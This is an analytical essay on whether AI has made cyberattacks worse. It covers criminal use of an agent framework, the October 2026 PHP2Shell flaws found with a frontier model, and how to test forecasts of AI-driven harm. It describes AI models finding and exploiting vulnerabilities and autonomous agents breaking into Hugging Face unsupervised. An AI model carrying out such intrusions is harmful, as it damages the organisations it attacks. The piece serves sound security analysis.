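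In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and so increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. When it reported the autumn 2026 rise, it described lower costs and greater persistence but no new kinds of weakness.

The autumn attacks partly support the explanation, since attackers did keep to familiar methods. But satisfaction with those methods can't explain why the volume of attacks rose when it did. The arrival of Artex explains the timing better, probably because, as the cost comparison shows, it removed most of the large set-up cost that gangs faced when they had to build their own software.

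That account fits Hughes and colleagues' argument that the criminal underground rarely invents technology but is good at adapting mature products from legitimate industry. Artex began as a tool for authorised security testing. Their data, which run to 10 July 2026, can't show whether Artex changed criminals' habits. Up to that date, they found agents mostly doing administrative chores and running bots. By then Claude had become a common coding assistant on the forums, but many users complained that they couldn't make money from what they built with it.

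Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, expect adoption to be uneven in this way. They think criminals adopt a technology quickly only when several conditions hold at once, and that adoption then surges. If they are right, the long indifference of criminals on the forums was weak evidence about what they would do in the months that followed.

Attackers could also stop preferring old methods to new exploits. In the example, they would earn more per hour from exploits than from working passwords by hand if the price of exploits fell from $200 per target to below about $131. They would still earn less than by having an agent work the passwords, so cheap agents may delay the switch to exploits even as they increase the number of attacks. Some attackers had already begun to switch to exploiting flaws. Verizon's figures, which Mishcon de Reya cites, show exploited flaws overtaking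 stolen passwords as the most common way in, although they don't show how many of those flaws were new.

The comparison is also different for an attacker who wants one particular victim. A criminal who finds no working password for one company can try the next, but a spy who needs a specific ministry's files can't switch targets. To that spy, an exploit may be worth far more than $200, or even $200,000. Governments with such aims have reasons to avoid destructive attacks, as Lewis argues, but the low price of phishing doesn't explain their restraint.

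Improved defences could give attackers a reason to change their methods even if AI stayed the same. If better login security reduced the gang's success with passwords from four targets in 100 to three, its profit from working by hand would fall to about $314 an hour, less than the $341 it could earn from exploits. CSIS is right to recommend stronger identity checks, since they would stop many of the attacks organisations now face. Some of the blocked attackers would then have a reason to try the skills that Zero Energy tests.

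## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and whether warnings prevented the harm

Some people accept that AI has made cyberattacks much more dangerous and say that defenders acted in time. An emergency in October 2026 is an unusually direct test of that claim, because millions of servers went without the fix meant to protect them.

The emergency concerned PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of websites use it, including those built with WordPress, and so do many routers, storage devices and firewalls.

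### From a harmless bug to an emergency patch

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody knew how to use them in an attack. In August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI programme for open-source software, found that attackers could use them. Building working exploits took two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the same two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell and could let a stranger take over a server without a password.

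OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two months that followed. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare (which carries and filters traffic for many websites) and others prepared protections. They planned to reach the companies that host most of the web before the public patch on 21 October. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the plan was meant to give defenders a head start. It depended on an embargo, an agreement among everyone who knew about the flaws to keep them secret until a set date.

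The embargo broke down in its last days. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told a team led by Dan Lorenc that something was coming in PHP. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Lorenc as saying that his team found the same problem that night by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". His team later released fixed versions ahead of the agreed time. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an anonymous forum user also leaked some details on 20 October.

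Many site owners now knew about the danger but had no patch, so they switched their sites off. French public bodies, the University of Vienna and the Internet Archive went offline for a time. The official fixes came out on the afternoon of 21 October.

### The forecasts and the first weeks

Whittaker, a security journalist, admits expecting a wave of mass break-ins. On 23 October, the mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* that the previous few days were probably the worst ever for cybersecurity, and that we might plausibly lose the entire internet within months.

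Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the 10 hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said its planners had expected attackers to move much faster. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security product Wordfence had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes, and that there was no confirmed break-in at any of the 5 million WordPress sites it protects.

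Two security firms announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Sophos decided it had seen only failed attempts. Palo Alto Networks had described a real intrusion at a European government agency but could no longer confirm that the attackers had got in through the PHP flaws, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). By 26 October, the best evidence of working attacks came from a Perplexity researcher who had recorded 35 takeovers, all on decoy servers set up to be easy targets (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

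A well-documented case on real systems followed two days later. The Israeli firm Dream reported that a suspected China-linked attacker had taken over 25 firewalls, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), a search found about 19,000 exposed firewalls, about 5,000 of which revealed their software version. The attacker narrowed these to the 240 that ran a suitable version and were in four chosen countries, then broke into roughly one in ten.

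The firewall attacker wrote a new exploit, whereas most of the autumn's AI-assisted attackers relied on existing tools. Dream thinks AI helped, because it found AI tools on the attacker's machines and the scripts looked machine-written. That evidence is circumstantial, but the case suggests that at least one group was doing the kind of work that exploit-writing tests measure.

On November 23, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw that gave attackers a similar way in. Still, 25 firewalls is a very small toll for flaws that had made people fear for the whole internet.

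### Whittaker's explanation and Hunt's

On 30 October, Whittaker gave three reasons for the mild outcome. Coordinated disclosure got fixes to the biggest hosts while keeping the details from most attackers. The flaws were also hard to exploit. Finally, people were lucky, and the next pair of flaws might be easier to exploit.

Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, had questioned the first of these reasons three days earlier. In *Weekly Update 527* (Hunt, 2026), he argued that the web contains a huge number of long-abandoned sites that nobody rushed to patch and that attackers had every opportunity to break into. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, many of these sites should have been compromised, but there was no sign that they had been. So the response can't be the only reason for the mild outcome.

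Hunt and Whittaker disagree less than this suggests. Hunt emphasizes whether the flaws were "readily exploitable", which is Whittaker's second reason. They differ over how much credit the response also deserves.

### Why the unpatched servers matter

We can learn little about a patch from a patched server that stays safe, because we can't see what would have happened without the patch. Doctors have the same problem with a patient who takes a drug and recovers, so they compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. In October, the unpatched servers were the equivalent of the untreated patients.

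On 22 October, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). The security company Qualys estimated that owners had patched only 0.13% of all PHP installations in the first 12 hours, according to *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a post by the security company Reput.io.

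There were 41 unpatched servers for every patched one. If attackers would otherwise have broken into the patched servers at the same rate as the unpatched ones, patching would have prevented one break-in for every 41 that took place. Even if attackers had secretly taken over 4,100 unpatched servers in the first days, patching would have protected only about 100 others. Assuming equal rates, patching can't have prevented a wave of mass break-ins in that period.

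But the first to patch were often large hosts and important organisations, while the neglected sites belonged disproportionately to people with little worth stealing. An attacker with a rare, working exploit would save it for valuable targets, as the firewall attacker seems to have done. Suspected North Korean hackers likewise drew up a list of 216 hosts, including banks, airports and government bodies. If the patched million included most of the targets such attackers wanted, the patch did far more good than the ratio implies.

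The low value of abandoned servers explains less about ordinary criminals. Greig reports that some of the attempts came from botnets, which can use almost any computer they capture. Their operators had good reason to take over abandoned servers and were trying to, so they probably failed because their exploits didn't work. A vulnerability researcher whose company had seen such attempts called many of the exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". *I want my Wednesday back* (Luitjes, 2026), by a developer who examined some of the public code, suggests that a quiet site with no special protection would be easier to break into than a busy one. If so, neglected sites were a fairly hard test of the theory that patching prevented the harm, which strengthens Hunt's argument.

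The difficulty attackers faced was partly luck, but it also depended on what experts withheld. Several expert teams could build working exploits. One startup told CNBC it had needed less than a day, and the security firm Trail of Bits described its own exploit as reliable on ordinary production servers. Adrian Sanabria pointed out at the start of the second week that Calif and Trail of Bits had kept theirs private. If either had published, the botnets might have had a working exploit.

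That restraint and Cloudflare's filters protected patched and unpatched servers equally. The filters could block many attacks on a site whether or not its owner had installed the fix. Comparing the two groups can't reveal a benefit that both received, just as a vaccine trial will understate the vaccine's value if vaccinated people also keep the disease from spreading to everyone else. Hunt's argument therefore counts against the patch more than against the response as a whole.

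It may also be too early to use the comparison. Marcus Hutchins told Greig that several attackers probably already had lists of unpatched systems to target once a good exploit appeared. The official fixes cover only PHP 8.2 and later, so servers on older versions will stay exposed until someone upgrades them or writes a special fix. Attackers may already have broken into some of them unnoticed, since no one monitors an abandoned site.

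### Who got there first

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, but attackers had caught up before the public patch was released. One of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. More attempts came in the early hours of 21 October, and they differed enough for Amazon to suspect several attackers.

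Amazon did not know whether those attempts would have worked on a real system, or how the attackers had learned of the flaws. They could have obtained the details from someone inside the embargo or found the flaws themselves. The second explanation is plausible because a model needed only one night once Lorenc's team knew that PHP was worth searching. "An embargo protects defenders only until someone else finds the same bug", Amazon wrote, and AI shortens that time.

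Whittaker's statement that the embargo "largely held" is therefore generous. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judges that the process broke down at the critical moment. Both descriptions are partly right. The embargo held for about two months, long enough for the largest companies to prepare, but it failed when small site owners needed it most.

The best argument for the response is that attackers could have found the flaws first. Suppose a criminal group or a government had discovered in August what Calif discovered, told no one, and spent two months making its exploit reliable. No server would have had a fix, and Cloudflare would have had no filter ready. Software that used the flaws to spread from server to server could plausibly have done damage on NotPetya's scale. By finding the flaws first, Calif and Wiz made that much less likely for everyone, including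 the owners of abandoned sites. Nobody knows how likely such an attack was to begin with, and we can't infer it from the events of October.

### The prevention paradox

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the result looks the same as if the warning had been false. This is often called the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase to describe measures that greatly help a population but offer very little to each person in it.

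The usual example is the year-2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People have argued ever since about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs prevented a disaster. Mowshowitz believes they prevented one and sees the PHP flaws as the same kind of case, except that the deadlines are now much tighter.

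Sceptics about the year-2000 work used the same kind of argument as Hunt. They pointed out that Italy and some other countries had prepared far less and seemed to come through about as well. Defenders of the work replied that those countries depended less on computers and often ran imported software that its makers had already repaired. The repaired software is another case of protection reaching people who had done nothing to bring it about.

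The comparison with Y2K fails in one important respect, timing. Most unrepaired programs had to handle the new dates within weeks, so it was soon clear whether they would fail. An unpatched PHP server is compromised only when someone attacks it with a working exploit, which might not happen until next year.

The paradox is a fair reply to anyone who treats a quiet outcome as proof that a warning was wrong, but it isn't evidence that the warning was right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the flaws were easy to exploit, the response had a 90% chance of preventing mass break-ins at the large hosts, and that if they were hard to exploit, there was a 99% chance of none anyway. Seeing none then gives a Bayes factor of only 1.1 in favour of "hard to exploit". Neglected servers would provide stronger evidence. If the flaws were easy to exploit, the chance that these servers would also escape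 for a week might be 20%, against the same 99% if they were hard to exploit, so their escape would give a factor of about 5.

So the evidence favours difficulty of exploitation as the main reason for the quiet first week. But that difficulty was relative to the attackers of October 2026 and the tools they had then. In 2024 the same bugs had seemed impossible to exploit, and two years later a small team with an AI model exploited them in a fortnight.

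### Record patching and the attacker's advantage

PHP was one case among many. Software makers issued fixes at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes' warning in June. If each fix closes a hole before an attacker finds it, this work might help explain why no cyber catastrophe had occurred in 2026 by early December.

However, a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. New exploits for the PHP flaws appeared within hours of the patches, and attackers tried them on Amazon's decoys almost immediately. Amazon concluded that attackers now move too fast for the usual deadlines of 7 or 30 days for urgent fixes, and that organisations should set deadlines in hours. A record number of fixes can therefore leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off for a while.

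In a September post that Martin summarises, David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, explains why so many organisations are slow and why AI may not help them much at first. He begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and they have to try it on systems that people are using, where a bad patch can cut off every employee who works from home.

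An outage caused by a company's own security team may look to its board much like one caused by an attacker. Someone therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it, which takes time. Chismon thinks automated defence is not yet ready to be relied on. He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and otherwise improving security by traditional means.

The PHP emergency supports his view in one respect. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution when officials there knew of no successful attack. In those first days, defensive measures visibly disrupted more services than attacks did. Closing a site was often sensible, but it interrupts service, and few organisations could do it every time a serious flaw came to light.

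In other respects, defenders did better than Chismon's argument would suggest. Finding a flaw and writing a fix are technical problems with fairly clear tests of success, and AI did well at both. The Internet Archive ran old versions of PHP, so its staff used Claude to write their own fixes and other models to simulate attacks, and the site was back within about a day. Most attackers spent the first week using exploits that failed, even though they could clearly tell whether an attack had worked.

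But the Internet Archive has capable engineers who were willing to work through the night. Many owners of old PHP sites have no engineers at all. The people who maintain PHP are also stretched, and AI is adding to their workload faster than new people join to check the results. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation gets more and more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same.

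Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, wrote during the emergency that defenders needed "to hold on for ~18 months". Häggström reasonably asks where that figure comes from. Chismon does not say when the attackers' advantage will end, and calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem.

Record levels of patching plausibly help explain why no catastrophe occurred, because a catastrophe would probably need a flaw that almost nobody had fixed, and defenders were finding such flaws first. Patching did much less to prevent the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC thought routine good practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

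## What observations would count against each view

Anyone who believes the warnings can explain the lack of a catastrophe in five ways: safeguards kept the best models from attackers, investigators missed the attacks, attackers preferred cheaper methods, too little time has passed, or defenders acted first. Some evidence supports each explanation, but together they could explain away almost any quiet period. Sceptics can just as easily dismiss every new incident as minor. For instance, they can blame the Hugging Face break-in on carelessness and point out that the autumn's AI agents used only known techniques.

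The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. But a single failed prediction rarely settles the matter, because the theory's supporters can blame some other assumption. Popper accepted such repairs only if they made the theory easier to test. His colleague Imre Lakatos judged a repair by whether it predicted something new that turned out to be true.

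When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had told them to look. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. Both proposals excused Newton's theory from a failed prediction, but they were respectable because other people could check them.

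The five explanations for the missing catastrophe also conflict with one another. Safeguards matter only if attackers wanted the best models, and most didn't if they preferred cheaper methods. Poor detection can explain the absence only if attacks have already happened, which contradicts the explanation that too little time has passed. Conflicting explanations can each be true of different attackers, but anyone who relies on all five should say which attackers each one covers.

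### A prediction for each explanation

For each explanation, including the sceptics' own, the table lists a prediction that rival explanations don't make or make less strongly. Incidents had already surged by December 2026, so a "rise" means an increase above the late-2026 level. Where no published forecast sets a date, the deadline is only a suggestion.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would refute it | By when | Which data would show it |
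|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores overstate ability | The best models fail against defenders who fight back | The best models often beat such defenders | Mid-2027 | Cyber ranges with security staff on watch |
| Safeguards | Attacks become more frequent and more skilled once an open-weight model matches today's best | Such a model appears and attacks stay flat for a year | End of 2028 | Breach reports required by law, and records of which models attackers ran |
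| Poor detection | Close inspection finds AI in many breaches that looked ordinary | A forensic review of a random sample finds little AI use | End of 2027 | Investigators' case files |
| Cheaper methods | Gangs ignore new exploits while stolen passwords work, and switch where login security improves | Gangs widely adopt AI-written exploits while passwords still work | End of 2027 | Breach studies that record how attackers got in |
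| Too little time | Harm grows the longer attackers have capable models | No growth by a date fixed in advance | End of 2028 | The same breach reports, plus loss estimates |
| Successful defence | Losses rise only among organisations that are slow to patch | Losses rise equally among fast and slow patchers | End of 2027 | Insurance claims matched with internet scans |

The open-model test has the clearest starting point, since the NCSC expects open models to reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra sometime in 2027. An open model could count as "matching today's best" once it takes over Zero Energy in most runs. If attacks then stayed flat for a year, it would be hard to argue that safeguards had been holding attackers back. The same result would count against the "too little time" view, at least for ordinary crime, because attackers adopted Artex within weeks of its release. A year without a catastrophe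 would be much weaker evidence, for the reasons given in the discussion of Bayes factors.

If attacks did rise, that wouldn't by itself show that safeguards had been holding them down, because another framework like Artex could arrive in the same month. Investigators would need to check which models the attackers were running, as the FBI did in the autumn, to see whether the extra attacks came from the new open model or from the same cheap ones as before.

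Testing models against live defenders is simpler, because AISI could run Zero Energy again with a security team watching. But a few failed runs would not be very reassuring. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. At that rate and about $170 a run, an attacker would pay less than $800 per successful break-in. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 in computing. The security team's time would probably cost much more.

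A forensic review needs to measure how much AI use its investigators miss. Suppose they examine 300 randomly chosen breaches and find signs of AI in 9, or 3%. The organisers could also secretly include 50 break-ins that they had staged with AI agents. If the investigators recognised only 30 of those, they would be missing 40% of AI use, and the best estimate for the real breaches would rise to 5%. That would still be low enough to refute the idea that a large number of AI attacks went unrecognised.

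The sample would contain only breaches that somebody had noticed, so it could never rule out well-hidden spying. The NCSC may have a better list to sample from. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, while its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise. A random sample of the alerted organisations would include many that hadn't reported anything.

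The patching test needs a fair comparison because organisations that patch late differ in other ways from those that patch early, as the unpatched PHP servers showed. An insurer could compare firms of similar size in the same industry. Suppose 2% of them claimed for a cyberattack each year before open models caught up. If the figure then rose to 4% among slow patchers but stayed at 2% among fast ones, fast patching would explain the difference. If it rose to 4% in both groups, fast patching would not have prevented the rise. If it rose in neither, the insurer would learn little about patching, because attackers might not have tried or a shared protection might have covered both groups.

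In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the UK's NCSC judged it almost certain that a divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The report gives no way to measure that divide.

Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or flaws in remote services. This figure is the baseline for testing the view that attackers prefer cheaper methods. The NCSC expects attackers to keep using familiar methods. In its annual review, the agency considers AI more likely to improve and scale existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

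But the 88% could stay the same even if gangs changed their methods completely. A break-in through a web application counts as the same type of incident whether the attacker used a five-year-old flaw or one that an AI model had just found. A useful test would count those two cases separately.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

These predictions give the direction in which the evidence should move, but not how far. A model that connects test scores to losses can provide numerical estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model for each of nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. The project came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

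Every model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps and requiring every necessary step to succeed. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do.

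In one scenario, criminal groups of about 10 people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy each company's files, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The estimates below are for attacks without AI.

| Factor | Estimate without AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | Judgement from data on criminal gangs |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | Judgement from data on criminal gangs |
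| Chance of success | 6.4% | Product of the chances for each step |
| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | Ransom and recovery costs, mostly from industry surveys |
| **Expected loss per year** | **About $102 million** | 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million |

The groups make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 128 times. The chance of success is low because many steps have to go right. For example, moving from the first machine to the rest of the network has a 65% chance of working, and encrypting the systems has an 80% chance. The damage consists of about $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each.

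Even these figures involve a good deal of guesswork, because gangs don't disclose their finances. Murray and colleagues checked them by working out what each criminal would earn. Earnings of perhaps $150,000 a year after costs seemed plausible for a Russian hacker, but unexceptional compared with the pay of security professionals in Western Europe or the United States.

In the next stage, nine security experts looked at tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve those tasks. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for this one scenario, and the group discussed their answers before making a second round.

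No data connect solving a puzzle to the number of ransomware gangs, so any estimate of that link rests entirely on expert judgement. Some experts gave odd answers, including one whose figure was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented experts. As a check, they also had the simulated experts do the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than 10 times as large.

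Uncertainty about the number of groups alone makes the estimated losses very uncertain. The simulated experts estimated that if attackers had a model that could solve every task, there would most likely be about 18 groups, with a 90% range of 5 to 64. If every other factor stayed at its value without AI, 18 groups would cause losses of about $180 million a year, 5 would cause about $50 million, and 64 about $650 million. Any total in that range would be consistent with the estimate, so total losses alone are a poor test of it.

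The separate factors are more useful because each explanation for the absence of a catastrophe corresponds to a different part of the calculation. If safeguards work, attackers can't get the model. If attackers prefer cheaper methods, they have the model but don't use it, so neither the number of attacks nor the chance of success changes much. If scores overstate ability or defenders have improved, attackers use the model but succeed no more often than before. If detection is poor, real losses rise but recorded losses don't. If too little time has passed, the new values haven't taken effect yet. Tracking each factor for a couple of years could show where the expected increase failed to occur.

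Murray and colleagues left out two of those parts. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the model, though they noted that the chance of getting access could be added as another factor. They also didn't model how defenders would respond. Both omissions make the predicted losses higher than a realistic forecast would be. But they may also have understated losses by asking for average damage and not modeling rare, enormous attacks separately, so the results are of little use for judging the risk of a catastrophe. They call the results illustrative and don't want them read as forecasts, but a forecaster could turn them into a forecast by adding the missing parts and setting a date.

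In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI models of autumn 2025 reduced the expected losses, a result surprising enough to be worth checking. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. Murray and colleagues suspect that the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty also contributed. Two China-based groups used Artex a year later, which is weak evidence against the prediction, since professionals would probably drop a tool that got in their way.

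### Dividing the blame for a failed forecast

When a forecast made in this way fails, a Bayesian network can help identify which of its assumptions was wrong. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. After observing one event, we can calculate how much to revise the probabilities of the others. The SaferAI models are simple networks of this kind.

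*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a model has become too dangerous. It found that AI companies' current thresholds often rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence. Google's threshold, for example, is met when a model's help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale", but Google gives no number for that scale. The startup Magic has a more testable threshold, which covers models that make it at least 10 times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

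Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one, and want to update their estimates as evidence comes in. For phishing, their case study, the proposed network would combine evidence about how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how many they send and how well countermeasures work. They describe a method without settling on a single threshold.

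An example with invented numbers shows how the updating works. Suppose losses from phishing will rise only if AI messages are convincing, criminals use them and spam filters fail to stop them. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 60%, the chance of a rise is 27%. A year passes and losses don't rise.

| Condition | At the start | After a year without a rise | After also learning that criminals did use AI |
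|---|---|---|---|
| AI messages are convincing | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| Criminals use them | 50% | 32% | 100% |
| Filters fail to stop them | 60% | 45% | 13% |

The quiet year hardly changes the first estimate, because it was already high. It mainly casts doubt on whether criminals use the messages. If a study of criminal forums then finds that they do, the quiet year instead casts doubt mainly on whether the filters were failing.

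The same reasoning applies to hacking skill. Repeated tests have given strong evidence that the best models can take over networks like Zero Energy, so a year without a catastrophe should mostly lower confidence in the other conditions a catastrophe needs. A sceptic who wants to count that year against the test scores would first have to show that the tests were unreliable. Even so, ruling out other explanations can lower confidence in a well-supported assumption. In the example, confidence in the messages falls further once someone has ruled out lack of use, and it would fall to zero if the filters also turned out to have failed.

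### Official forecasts that can be scored

The NCSC's assessments are easier to score than most warnings because British government analysts use terms with defined probability ranges. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

| NCSC forecast | Made | Probability | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
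| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2024 | Almost certain | January 2026 | Serious incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | May 2025 | Unlikely | 2027 | Arguably happened at Hugging Face |
| AI will further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | May 2025 | Almost certain | 2027 | Hours in the PHP case |
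| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale | June 2026 | Likely or highly likely | 2028 | Open |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | November 2026 | Highly likely | 2028 | Open |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to achieve their geopolitical goals | November 2026 | Highly likely | 2028 | Open, with no definition of "routinely" |

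NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the oldest forecast, specified in advance that an increase in the number, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had harnessed AI. Popper wanted this kind of commitment, but many other causes could produce the same increase.

Some of the forecasts now look too cautious. In the same assessment, the NCSC expected AI to give unskilled attackers no help moving through a network after breaking in. But the criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 had limited technical skills, according to Jackson and colleagues, and relied on it to penetrate networks and harvest passwords. In May 2025 the NCSC thought advanced attacks would still need skilled people to take part until 2027, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had nobody directing them.

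The Hugging Face case doesn't refute the May 2025 forecast, because the break-in was an accident rather than an attack, and events that a good forecaster calls "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten. But both errors were underestimates, which counts somewhat against the sceptics' claim that officials habitually exaggerate.

The forecast about AI-powered malware is the most specific of the open ones, but its deadline is unclear. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the deadline as "before 2028", while the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives it as "within two years", which would be November 2028. The probability assigned to the forecast about old technology is also unclear. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC considered it "likely" in June, but EconoTimes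 reports that a parliamentary answer in July called it "highly likely".

The forecast of "AI-powered malware" is also ambiguous. It could come true very easily if the term covers any malware that AI helped write, but it is much bolder if the malware has to query a model while it runs, as LAMEHUG does.

Even the stricter reading may be easy to satisfy. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the 12 months to May 2026. (Computer Weekly had given a similar number for January to May alone.) RUSI reports that the NCSC linked about 75% of the incidents in those 12 months to states. That leaves about 50 a year, or 100 in two years, that may have been the work of criminals. If each of those had only a 2% chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one in two years would be 87%.

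If the NCSC's forecast comes true, that will be weak evidence of how much damage AI is doing, because a single small attack would be enough to fulfil it. Its failure would be more informative. If a sceptic gives the same event a 50% chance, its occurrence would favour the NCSC by a Bayes factor of only 1.7, while its absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of 3.3.

Scorers also need to check how the agency defines its categories. Constantin reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, compared with 204 in the previous year's review. A real fall of 60% would be the sceptics' best statistic. But Horne said in 2026 that the rate was holding at about four a week, or more than 200 a year, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 80. The agency may have changed what it counts. Until it explains the difference, neither side can safely use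 the two figures to show a trend.

### What would count against the sceptics

The sceptic Bruce Schneier has changed his mind as the evidence has changed. Other sceptics could say in advance what evidence would change theirs, but they would need different tests because they doubt different things.

Marcus Hutchins doubts that the models are good and cheap enough to replace human hackers. He would be wrong if models regularly took over networks with live defenders for less than a human team would charge. The longer series of runs on a defended Zero Energy would settle that fairly quickly.

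Joshua Saxe accepts that models are becoming more capable but denies that attacks will grow in step with their abilities. AISI's estimate from February 2026 implies that the length of the tasks models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. Security firms reported a rise in breaches of 30% to 100% by December, so the evidence so far strongly favors Saxe. Several years of steady growth at that pace would still fit his view, but it would count against him if break-ins through newly found flaws increased several times over in one year, especially if the attackers had found those flaws with AI.

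James Lewis's argument relies on governments' restraint in peacetime. Evidence that doesn't involve AI already weakens it somewhat. Britain and EU member states blamed Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if it had succeeded, according to AsiaOne. Russia was at war with Ukraine, not Poland. A destructive AI-assisted attack by a major power on a country it wasn't fighting would be strong evidence against Lewis's view, even if it caused far less than $10 billion in damage.

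Sceptics who call each incident minor should say now what would be serious enough to count against their view. One possible standard is the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover. According to Constantin, it cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC thinks it contributed to the British economy's weak growth that quarter. An attack of that size carried out by AI agents would be hard to dismiss as minor.

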